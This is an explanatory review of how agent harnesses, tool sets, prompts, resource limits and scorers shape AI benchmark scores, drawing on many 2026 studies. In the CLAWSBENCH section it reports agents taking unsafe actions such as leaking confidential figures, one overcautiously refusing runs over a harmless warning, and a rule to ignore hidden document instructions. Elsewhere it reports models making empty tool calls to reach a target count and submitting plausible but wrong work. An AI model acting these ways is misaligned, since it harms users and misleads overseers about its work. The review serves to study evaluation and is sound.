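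Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in scores. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which extends Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Even the eight-point gap was about as large as chance could produce with so few tasks.

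Their design may understate the usual effect, because they gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on how to approach tasks. Prompts are one of the main ways harnesses differ. The remaining differences were in tools, memory handling and retries.

The harnesses produced different kinds of failure with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands was the only one to submit plausible but wrong solutions, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. A company might reasonably prefer Goose to OpenHands even at the same pass rate, because an agent that reports failure needs less checking.

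### What a bad interface costs

One explanation that fits these results is that a bad interface between model and harness can greatly lower a model's scores, but making the harness more elaborate once the interface is sound helps little. If so, a simple harness with a good interface should match the scores that companies publish for their models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested this with a harness called Simple Strands Agent in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026).

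Their harness runs one model in a plain loop, and most of the design effort went into making sure the harness's actions match the model's instructions. For example, if a model asks to replace a line of code that occurs three times in a file, the harness rejects the edit and explains the ambiguity rather than silently changing all three. After a successful edit, it shows exactly what changed. It also cuts the middle of long test output, because the failure summary is usually at the end.

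The harness also has a few adjustments for each family of models. GPT models edit files with a patch command whose format they were trained on. Grok 4.20 did better with separate tools for viewing and editing files, and it had trouble with line numbers. Telling Claude models to aim for 50 or more tool calls made them more likely to test their ideas, but Gemini and Grok often responded to the same prompt by making empty calls until they reached 50.

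Gupta and colleagues ran 38 models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 and Deep-SWE, a test that requires larger repairs. Of the 66 published scores they could compare with their own results, 44 were within the 95% confidence interval of their result, 17 were below it and five were above it. Four of the five higher scores were on SWE-bench Pro. Its public test environments accidentally include later versions of the code, which can inflate scores by up to 6.9%.

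This is good evidence that a model doesn't need an elaborate harness to reach its published score, but an elaborate harness could still help. With 445 runs per model on Terminal-Bench 2, the confidence interval for a model that scores 60% is about nine points wide, so a score can count as matched despite a real difference of a few points. Some published scores may also come from harnesses that were just as simple.

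The grid by Yao and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. Five of its seven harnesses had overall average scores between 65.3 and 66.3, although they included products as different as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The other two, Goose and Nanobot, averaged 62.0 and 59.7. The researchers read the transcripts and found some of what went wrong with these two.

Goose's low average is almost entirely due to one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 39 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode on the general tasks. Without Qwen, Goose's average on those tasks is slightly higher than Claude Code's. Goose has no tool for reading text files, because a model can read them with shell commands. Qwen repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that didn't exist, while other models used the shell.

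The missing tool can't explain the whole gap, however. Qwen made such calls on 33 of the 261 tasks inspected, or 13%, so even if all 33 scores had fallen from perfect to zero as a result, that would account for only 13 of the 39 points. In other runs Qwen worked out the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan it could carry out.

Nanobot had a more obvious defect. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it shortened the conversation so aggressively that it removed a tool's result before the model had seen it. In one of these runs, the agent repeatedly read the same small pieces of code and did not start writing its solution until its 46th request. A better model could not have used the deleted results either, but it might have found another way to get the information.

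A low score alone doesn't reveal whether an agent misunderstood the task or never managed to hand in its work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, separated the two with a measure called the valid completion rate. It is the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can score, whether or not it is correct. The points an agent earns from such runs are then

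$$J = \text{VCR} \times \bar{S}_{\text{valid}}$$

where VCR is the valid completion rate and $\bar{S}_{\text{valid}}$ is the average score of the valid runs. One agent might reach 40% by finishing 80% of its runs and solving half of those, while another finishes only half but solves 80% of them. The second has far more to gain from a harness that helps it finish. It might not get all the way to 80%, though, because the runs that broke down may have been on the hardest tasks.

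This Shanghai group tested four main models in each of four harnesses, using six benchmarks. No harness was best for every model and benchmark, and the harness with the best task scores did not always have the most valid completions. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had consistently high completion rates in all four harnesses, so the ability to cope with an unfamiliar interface seems to depend partly on the model. OpenCode ranked first across models and also had the highest average in Yao and colleagues' grid, so its lead is less likely to be due to one particular set of tasks.

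Whether an interface is bad depends heavily on the model. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compared SWE-agent with mini-SWE-agent, a pared-down version, on 100 coding tasks. Qwen3-Coder solved 57 tasks with mini-SWE-agent but only 22 with SWE-agent. Devstral-S did better with SWE-agent, solving 31 tasks compared with 22. GLM-4.7-F solved about half the tasks with either.

The choice of harness generally affects stronger models less. In Yao and colleagues' grid, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen), and Epoch AI also found larger effects on weaker models. GPT-5.4's collapse in CORE-Agent is a clear exception. The share of tasks a strong model completes in full can also vary more between harnesses than its average score does. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average in the grid, but its share of fully completed tasks varied by nine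 percentage points with the harness.

The claim that elaboration adds little also needs some qualification. In the three-by-three grid discussed earlier, checking each step and allowing the agent to go back added about five points to a harness that already handled errors well. *Zero2Repo* (2026) tested more recent models on building 17 whole software projects. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 projects with one harness and 12 with another, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 with one and 11 with another. Each result came from a single run, and a project counted as solved only if it passed every test. GPT-6 Astra's best run lost one project by failing two of 507 tests. The three-project differences could therefore be mostly chance, but they could also reflect a real effect.

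### Differences in cost

Two harnesses with the same score can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev report the most striking ratio, about 40 to 1. They divided all the tokens used in a set of runs, including failed ones, by the number of tasks solved. Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose, 841,000 in OpenHands and 1.15 million in OpenCode. The ratios for MiniMax M2.5 were similar.

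The figure for Goose is hard to believe. Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks with Qwen and took about 18 turns per task, so its average use per turn would have been

$$\frac{28{,}142 \times 24}{50 \times 17.96} \approx 750 \text{ tokens}$$

On every turn, the model normally receives its instructions, its tool descriptions and the history so far, which together run to thousands of tokens. The same calculation gives about 26,000 tokens per turn for OpenCode, which is much more plausible. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different type of record than the other two. They acknowledge this but consider the ratio sound because it uses totals. However, Goose's total probably leaves out most of the text that Goose resends on each turn.

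Yao and colleagues' data support this reading. In their tests OpenCode used 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose (331,000 against 249,000), but Goose cost more, at 28 cents per task against 24. Token counts are a poor guide to cost because providers charge much less for text that they have recently processed and stored.

Yao and colleagues also estimated costs at the providers' official prices, which gives a better idea of the normal range. On their general tasks, the most expensive harness for a given model cost between 1.6 and 12 times as much as the cheapest. The largest gap was for GLM-5.3-Flash, which cost 0.9 cents per task in Claude Code and 10.5 cents in Nanobot, with scores of 66.3 and 67.2. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost three times as much as OpenClaw but completed fewer tasks in full (25% against 31%).

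Sometimes the more expensive harness gets a better result. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Sonnet 4.5 solved twice as many tasks in SWE-agent as in the general harness, but the run cost $506 instead of $128, or about $15 per solved task instead of $7.50. HAL's figures ignore the discount for stored text, so the real cost of SWE-agent was lower. Whether the difference is worth paying depends on how much an unsolved task costs the company.

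Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models to estimate how much harnesses matter overall. In some cases, a specialised harness matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this with progress in AI models, which has cut the price of a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year. A good harness could therefore be worth two years of model progress.

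For each harness, Gundlach and colleagues plotted the lowest cost at which any model reached a given accuracy. The hundredfold figure may therefore reflect a change of model as well as harness, and it doesn't show that a company can cut its bill by 99% by changing only the harness. With Sonnet 4.5 in both harnesses, the costs on HAL's leaderboards differ by factors of about 1.1 to 4.

They also report that harnesses explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They fitted an equation of the form

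$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\ln(\text{cost}) + (\text{benchmark}) + (\text{model } or \text{ harness})$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks solved. Cost and benchmark alone explained 52% of the variation, after the usual adjustment for the number of terms. Adding a term for each harness improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

This result depends on the design in several ways. Strong models tend to be expensive, so an equation that includes cost attributes to cost some of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to the model. Claude Code ran only Claude models, so part of their advantage is attributed to the harness. The logarithmic scale also gives great weight to scores near zero. The gap between GPT-4.1's scores of 44% and 2% on SWE-bench Verified Mini counts almost five times as much on that scale as a rise from 50% to 68%, so a few combinations that score near zero can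 dominate the estimate.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Most of the specialised harnesses ran on a single benchmark, where the main alternative was HAL's general harness. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to this baseline and that a weaker one would make the other harnesses look much better. A stronger baseline would make them look worse. Gupta and colleagues' simple harness is also general, and few published scores beat it.

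### Newer models in the same harness

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, switching from the general harness to SWE-agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score about twice as much as seven months of progress in models did. In SWE-agent with extra reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 scored 54% and Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 scored 72%, a gain of 18 points.

Over a longer period, better models raise scores more than better harnesses do. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists results for models run in mini-SWE-agent on the full 500-task benchmark. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. No harness could add more than about four points to those scores. The corrected CORE-Bench shows a similar rise within Codex, from 85% for GPT-5 to 95% for GPT-5.4.

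Even these gains may not come entirely from a more capable model. Companies can train new models to work in popular harnesses, and the HAL team suspected that Anthropic had done so with Claude Code. A model trained this way would improve in that harness partly because it had learned the harness's tools, and it would lose some of that improvement in an unfamiliar one. A gain that appears in several unrelated harnesses is the clearest sign that the model itself has improved.

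A company with a working agent can get a large gain from replacing a bad harness only once. After that, most improvement has to come from better models or from changes to particular tools and budgets.

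## Experiments that change tools, computing resources and the division of work

Replacing the whole harness changes the prompts, tools, memory handling and retries all at once, so it rarely shows which change mattered. Other experiments keep the model fixed and change one factor at a time, such as the test machine's memory, the number of tools, or how much of the job the harness does itself.

### Moving the work from the harness to the model

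In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download trade records from a simulated data service and submit a clean copy with a short description and a log. The agent must fetch every page of records, retry requests when the service returns errors, and remove the duplicates and rows of totals that the service mixes in.

In the published version, the harness did nearly all of this, and the model only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited their own benchmark in September 2026 and report that Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

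The scorer was faulty too. It compared the number of records with the number the agent had reported and gave credit for logging a retry, but never compared the records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a correct set of records scored 0.987, and so did an invented set with a consistent description. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

The team then wrote a harness that left every decision to the model, and a scorer that checked the submission against the true records. The new score is

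$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{S+G}$$

where $S$ is the number of records submitted, $G$ is the number of true records, and $C$ is how many different true records the submission contains. An agent that submits 80 of 100 true records plus 20 duplicates scores 160/200, or 0.8. With both repairs in place, average scores over five tasks ran from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B.

To see whether one repair would have been enough, the team ran seven of the eight models on the task with duplicates, five times in each harness, and graded every run with both scorers. In the old harness, every model got 0.987 from the old scorer and a perfect 1.000 from the new one. In the new harness, their scores differed:

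| Model | New harness, new scorer | New harness, old scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Replacing only the scorer left all seven models tied, because each submitted the same perfect data, which the old harness had produced. Replacing only the harness let the models' work differ, but the old scorer graded it inaccurately. Llama scored 0.523 without submitting a single correct record, and four models with perfect data scored anywhere from 0.768 to 0.948. A reader of these scores would conclude that Sonnet 4.6 was much better than GPT-5 at this task, although neither made a mistake in the data.

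The repaired test also revealed that GPT-4o often failed to vary a page number that was off by one. In 30 further runs on this task, it succeeded in all 14 runs in which it varied the number and failed in all 16 in which it didn't. The old harness had hidden this weakness by fetching the pages itself.

The weakest models' scores of zero probably understate their ability. In an intermediate version, where the harness handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. When it had to write out the records itself, it submitted nothing usable. An agent with a programming tool would use a script for this. The team dropped a sixth task because it required 750 rows, more than any model could fit in one submission.

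Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, made the opposite change by taking work away from the model. In some of their tasks, each record contains only a pointer to the next, and an agent needs 30 calls to reach the end. They wrote a simple program to follow the pointers, and it raised the success rate by 96.6 percentage points on a set of tasks that needed either two or 30 calls. With the program, the model made only about one of the 30 calls itself, and token use fell from about 130,000 per run to 21,000. None of the gain is due to the model, though a company that needs the answer should still use the program.

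The harness also partly caused the models' failure without the program. In a related test, agents succeeded 85% of the time on chains of 14 calls and never on chains of 30. Each run had a budget of 128,000 tokens, and 69 of the 80 runs on the longest chains exceeded it. Some of those runs might well have succeeded with a larger budget.

### Memory and processing power

A coding agent's commands run on a machine with limited memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes running the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit. The score was six points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

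Under the strictest setting, any task environment that even briefly exceeded its resource allowance shut down, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of such infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1% but didn't raise the score significantly, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway.

Beyond triple the allowance, the extra resources helped the agent solve tasks. Between that level and no limit, the score rose by almost four points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. At least half of the gain must therefore have come from runs that would otherwise have failed without crashing. With more memory, an agent can install large packages or run memory-intensive tests.

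How much the memory limit matters depends on how a model approaches the task. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the standard data-science packages, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second approach, and it could change which of two models ranks higher even in a locked harness. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models, though the size varied. It did not rigorously test other companies' models.

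The six-point difference is between the two most extreme settings. Across the moderate settings, scores varied by just under two points. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, in a test of 227 problems with ten attempts each.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the settings are known to match. It also recommends that benchmarks guarantee each task a set amount of memory and shut the task down only when it reaches a higher limit. The two levels should be close enough that scores at one don't differ significantly from scores at the other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount. This is a sensible way to prevent crashes, but a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and two points may be enough to separate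 adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

### Why a long list of tools can hurt

The harness normally puts a description of every available tool in the prompt, so each added tool gives the model more to read and more ways to choose wrongly. Xu and colleagues measured the effect by adding deliberately useless tools to the same tasks, such as copies of a needed tool that searched the wrong region. Going from 8 tools to 128 lowered the success rate by 12.3 points on average across 21 combinations of model and settings. In that test, the harness hid the useless tools after the agent's first correct choice. When they stayed visible throughout, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

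The models mostly failed without picking any tool, rather than by picking the wrong ones. The harness cut off every response after 1,024 tokens, and for many models this limit included their private reasoning. When given 128 tools, some models used up the limit before making a call, which ended the run. In 391 of the 411 runs that ended this way with 128 tools, the model had not made a single call.

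The researchers then raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six combinations it had affected most. Their average loss from the longer list shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. The limit, a setting in the harness, had caused most of what looked like confusion. There were other causes too, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points although the limit rarely cut it off.

The extra tools an agent would have in a real company can raise its scores. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only the tools listed as necessary for each task with agents that had a whole catalogue. On a set of business-software tasks, the full catalogue raised GPT-5's success rate from 26.0% to 30.2%, evidently because the agent found uses for tools that weren't on the list. It also raised total token use from 27 million to 76 million, which works out to about 2.4 times as many tokens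 per solved task.

The same study added tools in stages and checked whether agents could still do the earlier tasks. The agents could no longer do some of them, even though the necessary tools were still there. In the paper's summary table, the worst relative loss was 5.3% when tools were added and 34.7% when the additions were specialist agents to which a lead agent could delegate work. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* page also gives the 34.7% result. The losses are larger in the paper's opening figure, at 12.1% and 46.4%.

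The one-third drop in passed tasks when agents were added amounts to only a few tasks, because the agents passed only about 5% of them to begin with. Judging by the transcripts, when a lead agent failed a business-software task it had previously solved, it was usually because it had stopped calling a specialist it needed, and seldom because a new specialist had misled it.

Whether more tools help also depends on the model's training. *TimeART* (2026) gave two models between 5 and 21 tools for analysing data that change over time. As the number of tools grew, the score of a Qwen3 8B model not trained to use them fell from 43.5% to 40.3%, while that of a model trained to use them rose from 48.5% to 57.1%. The trained model's lead therefore grew from 5 points to almost 17.

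Comparing results across different tasks can easily mislead. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell sharply on tasks that came with many tools. But the model also did worse on those tasks when it had no tools and had to click and type, so the tasks themselves were harder, and the effect of the number of tools can't be separated from the effect of task difficulty.

### Replacing many tools with a few general ones

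The software company Vercel has an internal agent that answers employees' questions about business data. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes cutting the agent's tools from 17 to two, one that runs shell commands and one that runs SQL database queries. The old agent answered four of five test questions correctly, and the new one answered all five. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

Five questions are far too few to establish a difference in accuracy, since the difference here comes from a single question. The savings are more convincing but also depend heavily on that question. Average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, a ratio of 3.5. The old agent spent 724 seconds, more than half of its total time, on the question it failed. Without that question, the averages are about 163 and 62 seconds, a ratio of 2.6.

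Vercel also changed several things at once. It dropped most of the instructions that had constrained the model, stopped choosing which information the model saw, and let it read the original files that describe the data. The company credits much of the success to the good documentation in those files. The test therefore doesn't show that the improvement came from having fewer tools.

*Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment at Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI. It compared agents on questions about software issues and code changes. An agent with an SQL tool answered every question correctly and cost $0.51, while one with only a shell answered 52.7% correctly and cost $3.34. An agent with both also answered every question correctly, because it could check its query results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the SQL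 agent. These results are compatible with Vercel's, because Vercel kept its SQL tool.

*The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, similarly found that neither a larger set of tools nor more elaborate ones reliably improved results. Simple tools worked well if the agent could combine them and they covered what users commonly want to do.

### Knowledge and instructions for office work

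Tools are also of little use to an agent that doesn't know how to operate them. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack and set agents 44 office tasks in them. They varied two aids separately:

- **Skill files** explain the commands for each service, and the agent opens them when it needs them.
- **A coordination prompt** gives ten rules, five for safety (such as ignoring instructions hidden in a document) and five for thoroughness (such as going through every item in a list).

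The experiment used 20 ordinary tasks to measure success and 24 tasks containing a hazard to measure safety. A run on a hazard task counted as unsafe if the agent did something harmful, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider. The experiment tested six models and four harnesses with various combinations of the aids, for a total of 33 conditions and 7,224 runs.

All six models ran in a harness called OpenClaw. Without either aid, they succeeded in 0–8% of runs and acted unsafely in 0–4%. With both, they succeeded in 39–63% and acted unsafely in 7–23%. Only five combinations of model and harness had all four versions of the experiment. The first figure in each cell below is the success rate and the second is the rate of unsafe actions:

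| Model and harness | Neither aid | Skill files only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% / 0% | 22% / 18% | 26% / 17% | 39% / 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2% / 0% | 26% / 48% | 27% / 13% | 41% / 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 8% / 4% | 55% / 18% | 62% / 14% | 58% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% / 0% | 58% / 9% | 58% / 15% | 56% / 13% |
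| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10% / 1% | 56% / 21% | 59% / 15% | 61% / 13% |

Either aid alone raised the two stronger models' success to between 55% and 62%, and adding the other changed little. The weaker Flash-Lite did better with both than with either alone. Stronger models can apparently work out the commands once they are prompted to use the available command-line tools.

The near-zero scores without aids come from missing information. Between 39% and 65% of those runs ended within three steps, and in one of them the agent said it had no access to email. Agents that did try often invented commands that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 1% of runs in OpenClaw without aids but in 30% in OpenAI's own Codex, whose built-in tool definitions supplied some of the missing information. With both aids, the two harnesses differed by only six points.

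Li, Choe and colleagues conclude that the aids matter more than the choice of model. This is true on these tasks, but only because the baseline agent was not told how its tools work. They also derived the prompt's rules from failures on 40 of the same 44 tasks, so the gains would probably be smaller on new tasks.

The low rate of unsafe actions without aids doesn't show that the agents are safe either, since an agent that is unable to send email can't send it to the wrong person. The researchers find that skill files make agents less safe and that the prompt counteracts this. The table supports this only in part, because adding the prompt to the skill files lowered the unsafe rate in three rows but raised it in two.

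Their strongest statistical evidence is the interaction for Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI, which is the effect of adding the prompt with skill files minus its effect without them:

$$(33-48) - (13-0) = -28 \text{ points}$$

Nearly half of this comes from the second bracket, where the prompt made an agent without skill files less safe.

A safety rule can also cause errors. In one task, a legal review included an instruction not to change any contracts until the client had been told. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code classified this as one of the hidden instructions that the prompt had told it to ignore, and changed all five contracts. GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe rate with both aids, 7% in OpenClaw, partly because it refused 39 runs after misreading a harmless authentication warning.

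### Scores with and without tools

Some benchmarks restrict what surrounds the model to try to measure the model alone. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions with short, checkable answers. AI companies often report two scores on it, one with tools such as web search and code execution and one without.

The score without tools is a reasonable measure of what a model knows and can work out alone. It doesn't measure how well the model knows when to look something up, which is a useful ability that also belongs to the model. The score can also depend on the token limit, for the same reason that a limit of 1,024 tokens stopped models from choosing a tool.

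The difference between the two scores is harder to interpret. In the *TimeART* experiment, the same 16 extra tools lowered one model's score by three points and raised the other's by more than eight, so a large gap may mean that the tools are good or that a company trained its model to use them well. One company's "with tools" setup may also include a better search engine or a larger token budget than another's. And because the exam's questions are public, a model with search can find the answers unless the company blocks the pages that contain them.

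ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks, restricts the harness instead. Its ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize leaves out of its main ranking any results from harnesses built specially for the games, because a developer who has studied the games could put part of the solution in the harness. A high score would then reflect the developer's insight, much as the ComtradeBench scores reflected the work of whoever wrote the paging and retry code.

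This is a good rule for testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. Like other locked harnesses, though, the plain setup may handicap a model that works best with stored notes or a longer memory. The rule also can't stop a company from training a model on similar games, which would move the developer's help from the harness into the model.

### Agents that write their own tools

All of these rules assume that someone other than the model decides which tools it has. But an agent that can write and run programs can make its own. If an agent in the experiment by Xu and colleagues had been able to do this and had written the program that follows the chain of records, the gain would have been much the same, but the credit would belong to the model.

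The ability to write such a program is part of the model's capability, because it would carry over to any harness that lets the model run code. The permission to run code, the time to write the program and the space to store it still come from outside the model. A strong model can use that permission to build many tools, while a weak one gains little from it, so two agents that start with identical access may soon have very different tools.

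One way to measure this ability is to have one model make the tools and another use them. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), leading models rewrite a simple harness, and a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then uses the result for web research, office work and general tasks. Each leading model gets up to 20 rounds of revision and 48 hours. Because DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses every harness, differences in its score, apart from luck, come from the harnesses and so from the models that wrote them. Each experiment ran only once, so small differences are weak evidence that one harness is better than another.

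This design leaves out an important question, whether models work best with tools they made themselves. To answer it, researchers would have to test every model with its own tools and with every other model's. A model that did well only with its own tools would show an interaction between model and tools, as some models do with harnesses built by their developers.

Self-improvement methods don't always help. Ke and colleagues tested Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites the harness's code in response to results. When the harness offered a growing set of tools, Meta-Harness raised GPT-5's success rate from 30.2% to 35.2% on the business-software tasks. On a second set of tasks, the rate went from 12.2% to 11.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. When agents wrote reusable procedures for themselves, the methods that drew on experience and feedback did best, and some simpler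 methods did worse than having no written procedures.

As agents make more tools for themselves, they can also have more trouble finding the right one. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes agents that build a library of small tools for scientific problems. Enlarging the library from 100 tools to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to similar tools, such as two calculators with slightly different assumptions, crowding out the right one when the agent searches the library.

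Saved tools also complicate comparisons between models. If a company changes the model an agent runs on but keeps the programs the agent has written, some of the new model's score will be due to the old model's work. Programs written by a person would have the same effect. A fair comparison has to start both models with the same library of programs, or with none, and give them the same time to add to it.

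## Tests of the most an agent can be made to do

A safety evaluator who finds that an agent can't do something dangerous has to ask whether it could with a better harness. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example of how a harness can hide an ability. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions that take two searches to answer, including one about who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query, so the model never found the right page in 128 attempts. When a revised harness searched instead for a name from the first search's results, the same model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts.

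Elicitation studies measure how much changes such as new tools or a larger budget can improve an agent's performance when the underlying model stays the same. Safety evaluators need these studies because criminals or a hostile government could make the same changes.

### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of web research may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by converting them into training compute, the amount of calculation it takes to train a model. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and defined it in four steps:

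1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model whose training took compute $C$.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a harness, and measure the new performance $p^*$.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that it would take to train a model that reaches $p^*$ without the improvement.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools had a CEG of more than 20 on those tests. On other questions, the largest model that Toolformer beat took only seven times as much compute to train as Toolformer. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

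Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. They included new prompts, harnesses and ways of choosing among several answers. Some took a lot of compute to run. For example, an agent harness called LATS had a CEG above 10 on a programming test but used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their numbers are minimums, because they only needed to find one larger model that the improved model beat. The Toolformer figure may also be too high, because the definition of CEG assumes efficient training, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on far less text than later research recommended for a model of its size. A CEG of 20 in arithmetic also doesn't make a small model equal to a much larger one at other tasks.

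The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, still cites gains of five to twenty times in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, tried to predict how such gains would grow but concluded that the data were insufficient, partly because nobody knew how well different improvements combine.

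Later studies mostly compare success rates directly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks how the strongest model in a simple loop and the strongest agent with the best harness from outside developers perform on SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harnesses raised the success rate by almost 40%. Even the newest model in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent, so a good harness improved results on this test more than a new generation of models did.

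The two lines had begun to converge by late 2025, and UK AISI couldn't tell whether harnesses mattered less or the benchmark had too few hard tasks left. By 2026, the best models had nearly saturated SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness, so there was hardly any gap left to measure.

### Letting an agent rewrite the harness

Building a good harness by hand is slow, and several groups now have agents do it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started from a harness with a single tool, which runs shell commands, and improved it over ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.4 did all the work, in three roles. Each round had four steps:

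1. A coding agent attempts all 89 tasks at least twice.
2. The system checks whether the previous round's edits had the effects that the editing agent predicted, and undoes those that didn't help.
3. A debugging agent reads the transcripts and reports why each task succeeded or failed.
4. The editing agent changes the prompt, tools, memory or other parts of the harness. It records which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break.

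The editing agent could not change the scoring program, the model or the model's reasoning budget. After about 32 hours, the best harness solved 77.0% of the tasks, compared with 69.7% for the original harness and 71.9% for Codex.

The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks that began to succeed after its edits, but only 11% of those that began to fail. Lin and colleagues also put each new part into the original harness separately. The new memory file, which contained 12 lessons from earlier runs, raised the score to 75.3%, while the new prompt lowered it to 67.4%.

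Because Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, some of the 7.3-point gain may be luck. Among ten equally good harnesses, the highest score will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. If chance gave each round's score a standard deviation of two points, picking the best of ten rounds would add about three points with no real improvement.

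The new harness also helped other models, with gains from 2.3 points (GPT-5.4, with either more or less reasoning) to 10.1 points (DeepSeek V4 Flash), so its benefit is not specific to one model. But these models attempted the same 89 tasks, and any lessons about particular tasks in the harness would help them all. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were not used in the search, the new harness raised the score from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, and used 12% fewer tokens.

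### Gains on new tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, repeated the search with three models on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2, holding out 34 tasks for testing. They also switched off a component that looks for existing harnesses online. The average score on the 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Each task is worth about three points, so the test could have missed a modest gain, though probably not one of seven points in all three models.

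They also tried spending the same budget on repeated attempts. With the original harness, letting the model make five attempts and pick the best raised its average score on all 89 tasks from 68.2% to 72.3%. The rewritten harness scored 67.4%. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, the model solved 82.0% of the tasks with the original harness and 79.0% with successive versions of the rewritten one.

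Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out where such gains come from. They compared the original harness $H_0$ and the rewritten one $\hat H$ with two further versions. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original with as much compute as the rewritten one, for example by taking a majority vote over ten runs. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the rewritten harness without the shortcuts that an AI agent and a human reviewer found in it. The gain then splits into three parts:

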